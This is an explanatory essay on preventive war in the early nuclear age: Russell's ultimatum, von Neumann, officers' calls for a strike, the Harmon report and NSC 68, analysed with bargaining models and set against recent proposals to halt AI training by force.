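# Preventive War in the Early Nuclear Age and Proposals to Halt AI by Force

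## What preventive war means and how the argument works

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a danger it expects to grow, when the other side is not about to attack. Between 1945 and 1954, a number of philosophers, scientists, military officers and officials urged the United States to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before the Soviets could match American nuclear power. The US government considered the idea and rejected it. Since 2022, several writers have made similar proposals about artificial intelligence, including a 2023 call for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, enforced by airstrike if necessary.

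These later writers fear superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Developers produce AI models through training runs, computations that use many thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) for weeks or months. The chips sit in datacenters, large buildings that supply them with power and cooling and that a missile can hit. During training, the developer adjusts the model until its behaviour scores well but does not write its goals in by hand, so the result may be misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend.

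The most important difference from the nuclear case is that a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the state or company that built it, whereas the Soviet bomb threatened the Soviet Union's rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) separate three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival may get ahead, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of its future to the AI. They argue that earlier arms races carried the first two dangers and that the third is new. The old argument for striking first applies fairly directly to a rival whose superintelligence obeys it, since that rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else. The argument applies less well to loss of control, because the builder would also be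 a victim. Anyone arguing for force in that case has to assume that the builder underestimates the danger or is afraid to stop alone.

### Prevention, pre-emption and enforcement

A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. William Haynes (2002), then the Pentagon's general counsel, quoted the military dictionary's definitions of pre-emptive attack and preventive war in his memorandum *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. A pre-emptive attack is based on "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". A state begins a preventive war "in the belief that military conflict, while not imminent, is inevitable", and that delay would raise the risk. The definition of preventive war had been in the dictionary since June 1961. The Department of Defense (2010) later removed it because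 it found no source document for the term.

Scholars usually distinguish preventive from pre-emptive war by timing, but they also look at who wants the war. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can trust the other to leave him alone, and if drawing first gives a large enough advantage, no peace between them holds. In a preventive war, only the side that expects its relative power to decline wants to fight now, while the other would rather wait. During the atomic monopoly (July 1945 to August 1949), when only the United States had tested an atomic bomb, only the Americans had a motive to start a nuclear war early.

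*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, finds that the distinction also matters to people because of how they assign blame. Observers excuse the pre-emptor because war was coming anyway, and condemn the preventive attacker for choosing war while peace was still possible. The study also finds that the line blurs for leaders in office, because a leader who believes that the enemy will certainly attack in ten years can regard rearmament as an attack already under way.

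Lawyers have tried to limit first strikes to cases where an attack is imminent. Their standard reference is the *Caroline* case of 1837, in which a British force crossed from Canada and burned an American steamer that was supplying rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". RAND's 2006 study *Striking First* explains that, on the traditional reading, preventive attacks fail this test, and force is generally lawful only in self-defence or with the authorisation of the United Nations Security Council.

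That second route leads to the enforcement of an agreed rule, which is neither preventive nor pre-emptive. The ground for acting is that a state has crossed a limit it accepted, so nobody needs to forecast how strong it will become. In practice the difference between enforcement and preventive war can be small. States adopt rules against acquiring a weapon because they fear what its owner might do later, and the Office of Net Assessment study observes that non-proliferation, like preventive war, accepts a lasting inequality among states. Enforcement also requires that the target has agreed to the rule. If the members of a treaty bomb a country that never signed it, the attack is preventive from that country's point of view, even if the members call it enforcement.

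### The nuclear timetable, 1945–1954

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, then dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than many American officials had expected. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be made hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The United States exploded a full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, and in March 1954 an American test in the Pacific reached about 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times the yield at Hiroshima.

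The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet figures are later estimates, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reproduces in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | US weapons | US total yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | – |
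| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 150 |

Other published series give higher numbers. Scott Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, lists 235 American weapons for 1949 and 2,063 for 1954. The nuclear historian Robert Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, treats the 1993 release as the official count. By either count, the United States had very few bombs until the last year of its monopoly, and its lead in numbers remained enormous after the monopoly ended.

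People at the time knew much less than we do now. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) put the Soviet stockpile at probably between 10 and 60 bombs, while the later estimate is 5. The magazine also explained that the American lead gave little comfort because once the Soviet Union had a couple of hundred bombs, it could destroy the centres of American industry, and more American bombs would not undo that. Advocates of preventive war worried about the absolute number of Soviet bombs, which was approaching that level by 1954.

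### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that one reason two well-informed governments may still fail to reach it is that states cannot commit to keeping a bargain in the future, and no higher authority can hold them to it.

His model has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, which divide something worth 1 in every period, without end. If they fight, A wins with probability w₁ today and with a higher probability w₂ from the next period onwards, and the winner takes everything from then on. Each state values a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain today, and war costs B an amount k. Once A has grown strong, it will demand as much as B would rather give up than fight over, which works out at w₂ + k(1 − δ) in each period. B can see this coming. Even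 if A gives B the whole prize today, B does better to attack at once whenever

δw₂ − w₁ > k(1 − δ)².

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, so the whole prize for ever is worth 10, and that war reduces B's payoff by 2. A's chance of winning is 0.2 today and 0.7 tomorrow. If B fights now, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. If it waits, it gets at most 1 today and 0.1 in each later period, because A will demand the other 0.9. That is worth 1.9 after discounting, so B fights. If A's chance stayed at 0.2, B could get up to 6.4 by waiting, and the two could settle.

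The war is wasteful, because A would have been willing to promise B 65 per cent of the prize for ever. B would have had 6.5 instead of 6, and A 3.5 instead of the 2 or less it could expect from war. But A would have every reason to break the promise once it was strong. The political scientist Matthew Kocher makes the same point without algebra in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (2013). Both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows more generally that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can produce preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and wars over territory that would strengthen whoever holds it.

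In this account, B can attack even if neither government is wicked or mistaken about the other. Fearon adds that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. This fits only part of the argument made for preventive war in 1945–1954. Its advocates feared Soviet leverage over Europe, but they also feared bombs on American cities. That second fear depended on a prediction about Soviet intentions, which the commitment problem does not supply.

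The model also allows for war to be avoided, because a rising state that expects to be attacked has a reason to limit its own strength, if it can do so reliably. Thomas Chadefaux goes further in *Bargaining over power* (2011). In his model, where both sides have complete information, shifts in power never lead to war so long as states can negotiate over the sources of their power. He cites demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes. Whether such limits work depends largely on whether the other side can verify them. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't easily be counted, unlike planes or missiles, which makes it harder to avoid war this way.

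*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a state on the verge of superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, chiefly because of the commitment problem. (The essay calls this war "pre-emptive", but it is preventive in the sense used here.) The reasoning fits a rival that controls its AI. If the AI is misaligned, a promise not to abuse the new power is of little use, because the builder will not wield that power. A promise not to build the AI would help, but each state may be unwilling to keep it unless it can see that the others are keeping it too.

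### The strike condition

A commitment problem explains why a state might want to strike. Whether it should depends on quantities that a short inequality, the strike condition, brings together. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens and p the probability that it happens without force. Let e be the share of that probability which force would remove, and C the expected cost of using force, retaliation included. A state that does nothing faces an expected loss of p × L. A state that uses force faces (1 − e) × p × L, and pays C on top. Force therefore beats doing nothing only if

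C < e × p × L.

Setting L at 1 expresses all harm as a fraction of the catastrophe. If p is 0.5 and force would halve it, e is 0.5 and the condition allows force to cause expected harm of up to 0.25. That could be certain damage a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, or a one-in-four chance of something equally bad. If p is 0.05 and e stays the same, the limit falls to 0.025. Two people who agree about weapons and retaliation can therefore differ tenfold on how much harm is acceptable purely because they disagree about the forecast. The share e matters just as much, and it is small wherever an attack delays a programme without ending it.

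The Pentagon's old definition, which refers to a belief that conflict is "inevitable", in effect sets p at 1. *Striking First* treats certainty as a matter of degree and gives less weight to the advantage of going first when an enemy attack is less certain. Its example of a bad forecast is Iraq, where the United States invaded in 2003 and found neither a large arsenal of biological and chemical weapons nor a substantial nuclear programme.

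With a large enough L, however, the condition holds for almost any act. Suppose the unit of harm is a war that kills a hundred million people, and someone values human extinction at a million units because it would also prevent all future generations. If p is one in a thousand and e is one in a hundred, then e × p × L is 10, and the inequality permits ten such wars to lower the risk of extinction by one chance in 100,000. Officials have reasoned similarly. The American National Security Strategy of 2002, quoted in the Foreign Policy Association's *Reclaiming Preemption*, held that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", even if the time and place of the attack are uncertain. Haynes argued that a threat need not be as demonstrably imminent if the possible harm and its probability have grown. According to *Striking First*, most legal scholars disagreed and thought the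 size of the possible harm does not affect whether striking first is legal.

Part of the trouble is that people increase L on only one side of the inequality, even though force can itself cause a catastrophe. Let q be the probability that force causes a loss as large as L, and let c be all other losses from using force, so that C = q × L + c. Dividing by L turns the condition into q + c/L < e × p. As L grows, c/L approaches zero but q stays the same. Someone who thinks the stakes are nearly infinite therefore still has to show that force removes more risk than it adds.

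The other weakness is that the strike condition compares force with doing nothing, and governments are seldom confined to those two. Suppose that a treaty, or deterrence, would remove a share a of the probability at a cost K. Force now has to beat that alternative, and the condition becomes

C < (e − a) × p × L + K.

If p and e are still 0.5 and L is still 1, an alternative that removes 0.4 of the probability at a cost of 0.02 lowers the highest acceptable cost of force from 0.25 to 0.07. Powell describes a similar comparison as a separate cause of war, since a state may prefer to fight if arming forever to deter an attack would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Haynes wanted to loosen the requirement that a threat be imminent, but he still required a state to have first pursued non-military remedies "to no avail". When the Soviet Union was first developing nuclear weapons, the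 United States had the alternative of deterrence and chose it. *Striking First* cites this choice as an example of the common response when a threat is fairly uncertain and an attack looks only marginally better than the alternative.

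## The case for attacking the Soviet Union first, 1945–1954

Advocates of preventive war doubted that deterrence would hold once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs. They expected Stalin either to start a war then or to use the threat of one to take over Western Europe. If they were right, waiting could not keep the peace for long, and the West would do better to fight while it alone had the bomb.

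The British philosopher Bertrand Russell summarized the argument at Westminster School in London in November 1948, when an audience member asked whether Britain could survive another war. He replied that if the Soviet Union persisted in its aggressive policy, the West could fight before the Soviets had the bomb and win fairly quickly, fight afterwards and win with terrible losses, or submit. Ray Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994) quotes the published record, in which Russell calls submission unthinkable and the choice between the other two clear.

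Much of the argument rested on the memory of the 1930s. According to the Office of Net Assessment study, advocates reasoned that the West should have attacked Hitler's Germany early and should now do the same to Stalin's Soviet Union. Russell, who had supported appeasing Hitler, wrote in a 1946 essay that he had been wrong, because each concession encourages a larger demand until one demand proves intolerable. According to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121383*, an entry in the catalogue of his letters, five American periodicals refused the essay before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it.

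A later war also looked much worse from Europe than from America. A press report of October 1947, *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, describes a lecture in Amsterdam in which Russell said he expected new Soviet demands as soon as the Soviets had a store of bombs. If war followed, he said, Soviet troops would occupy the Continent and American troops would occupy Britain. The Americans would then bomb the Continent while the Soviets bombed Britain.

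Under the strike condition, the case for fighting now depends on how likely the later war is. According to David Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Russell put the chance of war at six to four in the early 1950s. At those odds, an early war that was certain to prevent the later one would have to do less than 60 per cent as much harm to be the better choice. Advocates thought it would do far less harm, because only one side would have atomic bombs. They also counted Soviet domination as a second possible disaster, which made waiting look even worse.

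### The Baruch Plan

Some advocates wanted the West to demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and to go to war only if it refused. The Soviet Union had a specific plan to accept or reject from June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations on behalf of the United States.

Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead directly to a bomb, including uranium mines and the plants that produced the explosive material. It would license and inspect other atomic work. A state that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

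In theory, this solved the commitment problem. Neither side would have had to rely on the other's promise not to build bombs, because a third party would have controlled the materials. Punishing a violator would also have counted as enforcement rather than preventive war.

The two governments could not agree on who should give up what first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, and then trust them to hand the bombs over. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones first, working out controls later, and keeping the veto. To Washington, that meant disarming in return for a promise it could not check. Moscow also expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it in the new authority. At the end of 1946 the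 UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviets could still block the plan in the Security Council. By mid-1948 the talks were deadlocked.

### Russell's ultimatum

Within days of Hiroshima, Russell thought of a similar scheme and of imposing it by force. *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell 1945) proposed an international authority with the sole right to make the new bombs and with armed forces to guard the world's uranium. He doubted that either Washington or Moscow would agree. But he thought America could use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except in the United States and among its close allies. "If one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief", he wrote, and America would win them. He considered forced disarmament less desirable than a voluntary agreement but better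 than the destruction of civilised life. He expected American respect for international justice to rule it out.

In October 1945 he described the ultimatum in more detail in the magazine *Cavalcade*. The United States and its allies would form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets still refused after having time to reflect, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". Perkins finds four conditions for such a war in the article: peaceful persuasion must have failed, the war must be winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government must be democratic, and the purpose must be to create a system in which wars are less likely. The Soviets could have kept socialism, but they would have lost the right to arm and make war as they chose.

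Russell was much too confident that the war would be short. Outsiders did not know how few atomic bombs the United States had. Even in 1949, the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services), estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy only 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It also warned that the attacks could strengthen the population's will to fight (Gian Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000).

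The rest of Russell's case depended on whether the Soviets would give in. An ultimatum leads to war only if the other side refuses, so its expected harm is roughly r × H, where r is the chance of refusal and H is the expected harm from attacking. If r is 0.1, the expected harm is a tenth of that from an attack, and an ultimatum could achieve more because an agreement would bring in inspectors. If r is 0.9, the expected harm is nearly as great as that from an attack, and the warning gives the enemy time to prepare.

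Until the end of 1947, Russell usually told the public that the Soviets were unlikely to refuse. In November 1945 he assured the House of Lords that they would see the case for international control if it were put to them convincingly. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", and that he was inclined to think Russia would acquiesce. He was apparently less optimistic in private. Nine days before that speech, he had written to Albert Einstein that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia.

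Events in 1948 made Russell more pessimistic. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February, and in June the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. In a March article, he still recommended the ultimatum but offered no opinion on how Moscow would respond. In April he listed six possible futures in the magazine *Horizon*. He most wanted the two sides to divide the world and leave each other alone, which he thought unlikely. His second choice was an early war that America won.

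In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, that "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established". He did not think the Russians would yield without war, and he expected the war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries". He still thought the war worthwhile. This letter is the strongest evidence against him, because he was recommending a threat that he expected to fail.

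The Westminster School talk is harder to interpret. In the main part, Russell recommended building up the Western alliance and hoping that the Soviets would see they could not win a war, which amounts to deterrence. But he also said that the alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world" until mankind had learned better. His remark about choosing between war, a worse war and submission came in answer to a question. Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, remembered him as openly advocating a nuclear strike. Blitz replied that the remark applied only if Soviet policy stayed the same, and that Russell had asked for the words stating this condition to be italicised before publication. Lawson answered that Russell had expected the policy to continue. If he did, the condition made little practical difference.

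Russell returned to the threat on 3 September 1949, in an article urging the West to insist on international control "even to the point of war, if necessary". The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb five days earlier, but the West did not yet know it.

Accounts differ on whether Russell kept advocating preventive war after that. The Spectator (1996) claims that he repeated his view in 1950 and extended it to hydrogen bombs. Andrew Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his "recent statements" on the desirability of preventive war. The vote is weaker evidence than his own articles because it reflects how his critics understood him. Perkins thinks it is a mistake to say that Russell still advocated preventive war by then, although Russell still preferred war to Soviet rule over the whole world.

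### Denials and an admission

Eight days after the Westminster talk, Russell told *The Observer* that he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make that readiness clear to Moscow, but had not urged immediate war. In 1951 he wrote to the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might induce the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he told *The Nation* that the story of his support for "a preventive atom war" was "a Communist invention". The following year, Marseille published the 1948 letter.

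In March 1959, John Freeman asked Russell in a BBC interview whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", Russell said. He added that he had not advocated a nuclear war. He had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan, and had thought it might be necessary to fight if they kept refusing. He said they would probably have given way, but "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

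A reader then asked how this fitted with the 1953 denial, and Russell replied that he had completely forgotten his earlier view. Perkins finds that hard to believe, since the 1953 letter refers to the 1951 one, which admits that he had held the view. He suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons, wanted to draw attention away from the letter to Marseille. Blitz thinks that Russell, old and tired of the same accusation, began to repeat his critics' mistakes. Neither explanation can be proved. It is easier to establish what Russell advocated in the 1940s, because he left more than a dozen articles and speeches.

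Scholars disagree mainly about what to call Russell's position. Perkins distinguishes between saying the West ought to attack and saying it ought to attack unless the Soviets accept international control. He also asks whether the person making the threat expects it to work. In his view, Russell's public position up to 1947 was conditional and hopeful, and only the letter to Marseille recommended an ultimatum in the belief that Moscow would refuse. Perkins considers that letter morally close to advocating war outright.

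Blitz denies that Russell ever publicly advocated preventive war. He argues that Russell proposed a "conditional threat of war" whose purpose was to prevent war. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to obtain a confession, rather than to a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. Blitz also draws on the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that threatening to do something wrong can be right if the threat itself has good enough consequences.

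Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, objected that this makes the proposal sound too mild. In Blitz's original wording, the West would respond to a Soviet refusal by threatening war, whereas Russell wanted it to go to war. Blitz, in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, revised the wording but still maintained that a refusal should lead to a second decision about whether to fight. He thought Russell's proposal was more like the 2001 American ultimatum to the Taliban, which told them to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders or face attack, than the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States gave Iraq no way to avoid.

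A third scholar, Douglas Lackey, rejects the distinction between conditional and unconditional calls for war. He argues that an ultimatum demanding the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty was bound to fail. He also thinks that being ready to start a nuclear war is wrong, however unlikely the war is. He compares Russell to a maniac who resolves to kill the next woman he meets in a pink polka-dot skirt, a comparison Blitz and Perkins find unfair.

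Perkins has the stronger argument about terms. The Taliban were sheltering people who had already attacked the United States, while Russell would have had the West fight a country that had not attacked it and had never agreed to the rule it was supposed to obey. If the Soviets had refused, the war would have been preventive. Lackey goes too far in the other direction, because a demand that the other side can meet leaves it a way out. How much that counts in Russell's favour depends on r, and Russell changed his mind about r.

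Russell did not take some alternatives seriously enough. Einstein wanted to invite the Soviets into a world government and, if they declined, to set one up without them and keep the invitation open. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion, warned in 1947 that threats could make it too damaging for Moscow to yield, even if yielding was otherwise sensible. If Kennan was right, an ultimatum would itself have raised r. Blitz finds no sign that Russell answered Kennan.

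### Calls for an outright strike

Other advocates wanted to attack without first giving the Soviets an ultimatum. The most famous was John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and advised the American government on weapons. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he supposedly said, and then argued for an earlier hour as well. Blitz traces the remark through two later books to *Passing of a Great Mind*, an article that Clay Blair published in *Life* in February 1957, shortly after von Neumann's death. The evidence is therefore a journalist's report that appeared too late for von Neumann to confirm or correct. The remark is consistent with what he told a Senate committee in 1955, that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people.

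Whether or not he said it, the remark is the logical conclusion of the argument. If war is certain and the American advantage shrinks every day, there is always a reason to attack sooner. The argument fails if war is only probable, because waiting might then avoid it altogether, or if the West can use the time to improve its own position.

Winston Churchill, who led the opposition in Britain from 1945 to 1951, made his suggestions in private. In April 1948 the American ambassador in London, Lewis Douglas, told Washington that Churchill wanted to order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and to destroy their cities if they refused. This was an ultimatum like Russell's, though with a different demand, and Douglas's official report describes what he heard himself. According to an FBI memorandum, Senator Styles Bridges said Churchill had gone further in 1947, telling him that the American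 president should declare the Soviet Union a danger to world peace and attack it. This is hearsay, since an official was writing down what Bridges remembered Churchill saying.

In the late 1940s, TIME's article *Pax Americana* reported that "cocktail-party pundits" in the United States were asking why America did not bomb Russia now. Some called the idea "anticipatory retaliation". Others argued, much as Russell had, that a single calculated war was the quickest way to world government.

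The idea became a national controversy in August 1950, two months into the Korean War, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". TIME quoted him as proposing "a war of aggression for peace", which is blunter than the sentence Gentile quotes. Matthews did not propose a date or a plan of attack, and "compel cooperation" leaves some room for an ultimatum.

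General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, where the Air Force trained senior officers, was more specific. In an interview published in September 1950, he offered to carry out the attack if ordered. TIME quoted him as saying, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." The government disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force removed Anderson from his post.

The quotation comes from an interview, but Anderson had made the argument for years in his writing and lectures. In a 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, he wrote that an enemy commits an "overt act of war" when it builds a force intended to destroy the United States. He claimed that destroying that force before the enemy could use it was defensive. He reasoned that most bombers would always get through, so the only effective defence was to destroy them, and the industry behind them, on the ground. Under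 this definition, hardly any war would count as preventive, because the enemy's arming would already count as an attack. The same argument could also have justified a Soviet strike on the United States, which had far more atomic bombs.

Other officers held similar views. Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war, fought largely with atomic weapons, in a classified memorandum of April 1948. Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in an Air Force journal that year that the public should learn enough about the atomic danger to let its leaders act first. Gentile gives both as evidence that the idea was widespread in the armed forces. But the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that before 1950 preventive war had been a live issue only among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans.

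The discrepancy exists partly because Gentile includes officers who wanted to strike if they learned that the Soviets were preparing to attack. Some of those cases are closer to pre-emption than to preventive war. Perkins has a related problem when he cites the secret war plans Broiler and Trojan as proof that the Pentagon favoured a surprise attack. Gentile describes Broiler as a plan for an early atomic campaign against Soviet industry. A plan for how to fight a war does not show that anyone had recommended starting one.

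### From public debate to secret studies

By September 1950 preventive war was a familiar enough subject for TIME to set out the arguments for and against war in 1950, in 1953 and later. The argument for 1950 was that the American lead in effective atomic power would never be greater. TIME rejected it on military grounds. It reasoned that by "nests" Anderson must have meant bomb factories, and that bombing those would not destroy the bombs the Soviets had already made and hidden. It also argued that the Red Army would meanwhile overrun Western Europe, which had almost nothing to stop it.

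TIME argued that the Soviet leaders could then give up their ruined cities and run the war from the industrial centres of Western Europe. The Americans would have to bomb their allies, invade a continent the Red Army was defending with atomic weapons, or leave it in Soviet hands. The magazine called a preventive war in 1950 "military nonsense" and said that the moral question might not arise.

TIME did not recommend leaving the Soviets alone, however. It called for the West to start arming at once for a possible showdown in 1953, with sixty good divisions in Western Europe. By then the Soviets would have more bombs, but the Red Army would have to fight hard for Europe while relying on supplies from factories that American bombers could destroy. TIME argued that this gave the West a better chance of winning in 1953 than in 1950, despite its smaller atomic lead. It also hoped that a strong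 defence would persuade Moscow to stop expanding. This is a good answer to von Neumann's reasoning, because it shows that the side with the shrinking lead in bombs could still gain by waiting.

TIME accepted that nobody could predict the Kremlin's reaction with certainty and that arming might provoke an attack, but it judged that staying weak was more likely to provoke one. The advocates of preventive war were also guessing at probabilities, but they proposed a war that could not be undone if they had guessed wrong.

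The military had discussed the question within the government since at least 1947. In December of that year, a board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, delivered its final report on the atomic tests at Bikini. The board warned that a surprise attack with atomic and biological weapons could depopulate vast areas, and said that the United States must be ready to take offensive measures before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House and bracketed these paragraphs so that the president could consider them as a political decision. In a covering letter, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal described legislation that would redefine aggression and require the president, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent an atomic attack.

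These papers show that the country's most senior officers thought the president should consider striking first, but not that they wanted a war at a time of America's choosing. A law about "incipient attack" could cover bombers preparing for take-off, where striking first would be pre-emption, or a factory a year away from its first bomb, where it would be preventive war. Gentile reads the proposal as a move towards preventive war, and Anderson's definition of aggression shows how easily it could have become that.

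The question came up again after both countries had tested thermonuclear weapons. David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), a history of American nuclear planning, describes two papers that addressed it. An Air Force study of August 1953, *The Coming National Crisis*, warned that the United States would soon face a Soviet threat it could not manage, and that before then it would have to choose between relying on the Soviet leaders' restraint and preparing for decisions that might involve general war. In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs went further and suggested considering whether to bring on a war deliberately, before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to endanger the American mainland.

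Both are official documents, which makes them better evidence than von Neumann's remark or the stories about Churchill, but they were staff studies that the government never adopted as policy. Their deadline for action was also later than Russell's. In 1945 he had wanted America to act before the Soviets had any bombs, whereas the officers argued for acting before the Soviet Union could destroy the United States.

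## Why the United States government refused

The Truman and Eisenhower administrations both considered preventive war and rejected it. Truman's did so in a secret policy paper in April 1950 and again in public that September. Eisenhower's did so in 1954 and early 1955, after the president himself had raised the question more than once. Their reasons were rather different because the military position had changed so much in between. In 1950, officials doubted that an American attack would defeat the Soviet Union. By 1954, they expected an attack to devastate the country, and worried more about retaliation by Soviet bombers and about who would govern what was left of the Soviet Union.

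### What the bombers could do

In October 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. Six officers, two from each service, studied the question under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force and reported in May 1949. The war plan they examined, Trojan, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on seventy urban areas, more than twice as many bombs as the United States had in 1948. The first wave would take about thirty days, and further attacks with atomic and conventional bombs would follow.

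In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues expected the bombing to cause as many as 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties among the 28 million people in the target cities. Oil refining would suffer worst, and aviation fuel would soon run short. The Soviets would lose 30 to 40 per cent of their industry, but they could repair the loss unless more attacks followed. The officers did not think that the bombing alone would make the Soviet leaders surrender or weaken their control of the population. The Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the war against Germany as the bombing was expected to kill, and had kept fighting.

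These estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs had left the chances of delivery to a separate study. In other respects, the Chiefs thought the report was too pessimistic. They pointed out that the planners had chosen targets to do the most damage to vital industries such as oil, and that so much destruction so quickly would slow repairs. They also regarded the psychological conclusions as informed opinion on a question nobody could settle.

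The report was most discouraging about Western Europe. Harmon and his colleagues thought that the offensive would not seriously reduce the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Fuel shortages would slow the advance later, but the timing depended on Soviet stockpiles, about which the Americans knew little. The committee used an intelligence estimate that did not account for American atomic attacks, because nobody had told the intelligence officers how large the attacks would be. They expected the heaviest Soviet fighting to come in about the first ninety days, by the end of which the Soviets might have overrun Western Europe, Scandinavia, mainland Italy and most of Turkey. America's allies would thus have suffered a Soviet occupation before the bombing took full effect.

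Trojan assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. A surprise American attack might have caught the Soviet army less ready to march, so the report is weaker evidence about how Europe would have fared in a preventive war than about what bombs would do to factories. Its findings on factories weakened the case for striking first, because they suggested that e, the share of the danger that force removes, was small. After Trojan, the same government would still have ruled the Soviet Union, with most of its industry, a population more hostile to the United States, and a better reason to build atomic bombs. To stop it for good, the Americans would have had to invade after the bombing.

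The committee still wanted the United States to have an offensive force able to deliver as many bombs as possible, and it called the advantages of using the bomb early in a war "transcending".

### The passage on war in NSC 68

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led Truman to ask for a review of American strategy. A group from the State and Defense Departments wrote it under Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of the State Department's planning staff. The review, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, considered carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, and going to war, but recommended rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies.

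Nitze's group stated the case for war fairly. Its supporters argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its armies only because that suited it. Some added that democracies would probably mobilise their resources only in a war. The group called this a powerful argument in light of history and said the West would have to prove it wrong.

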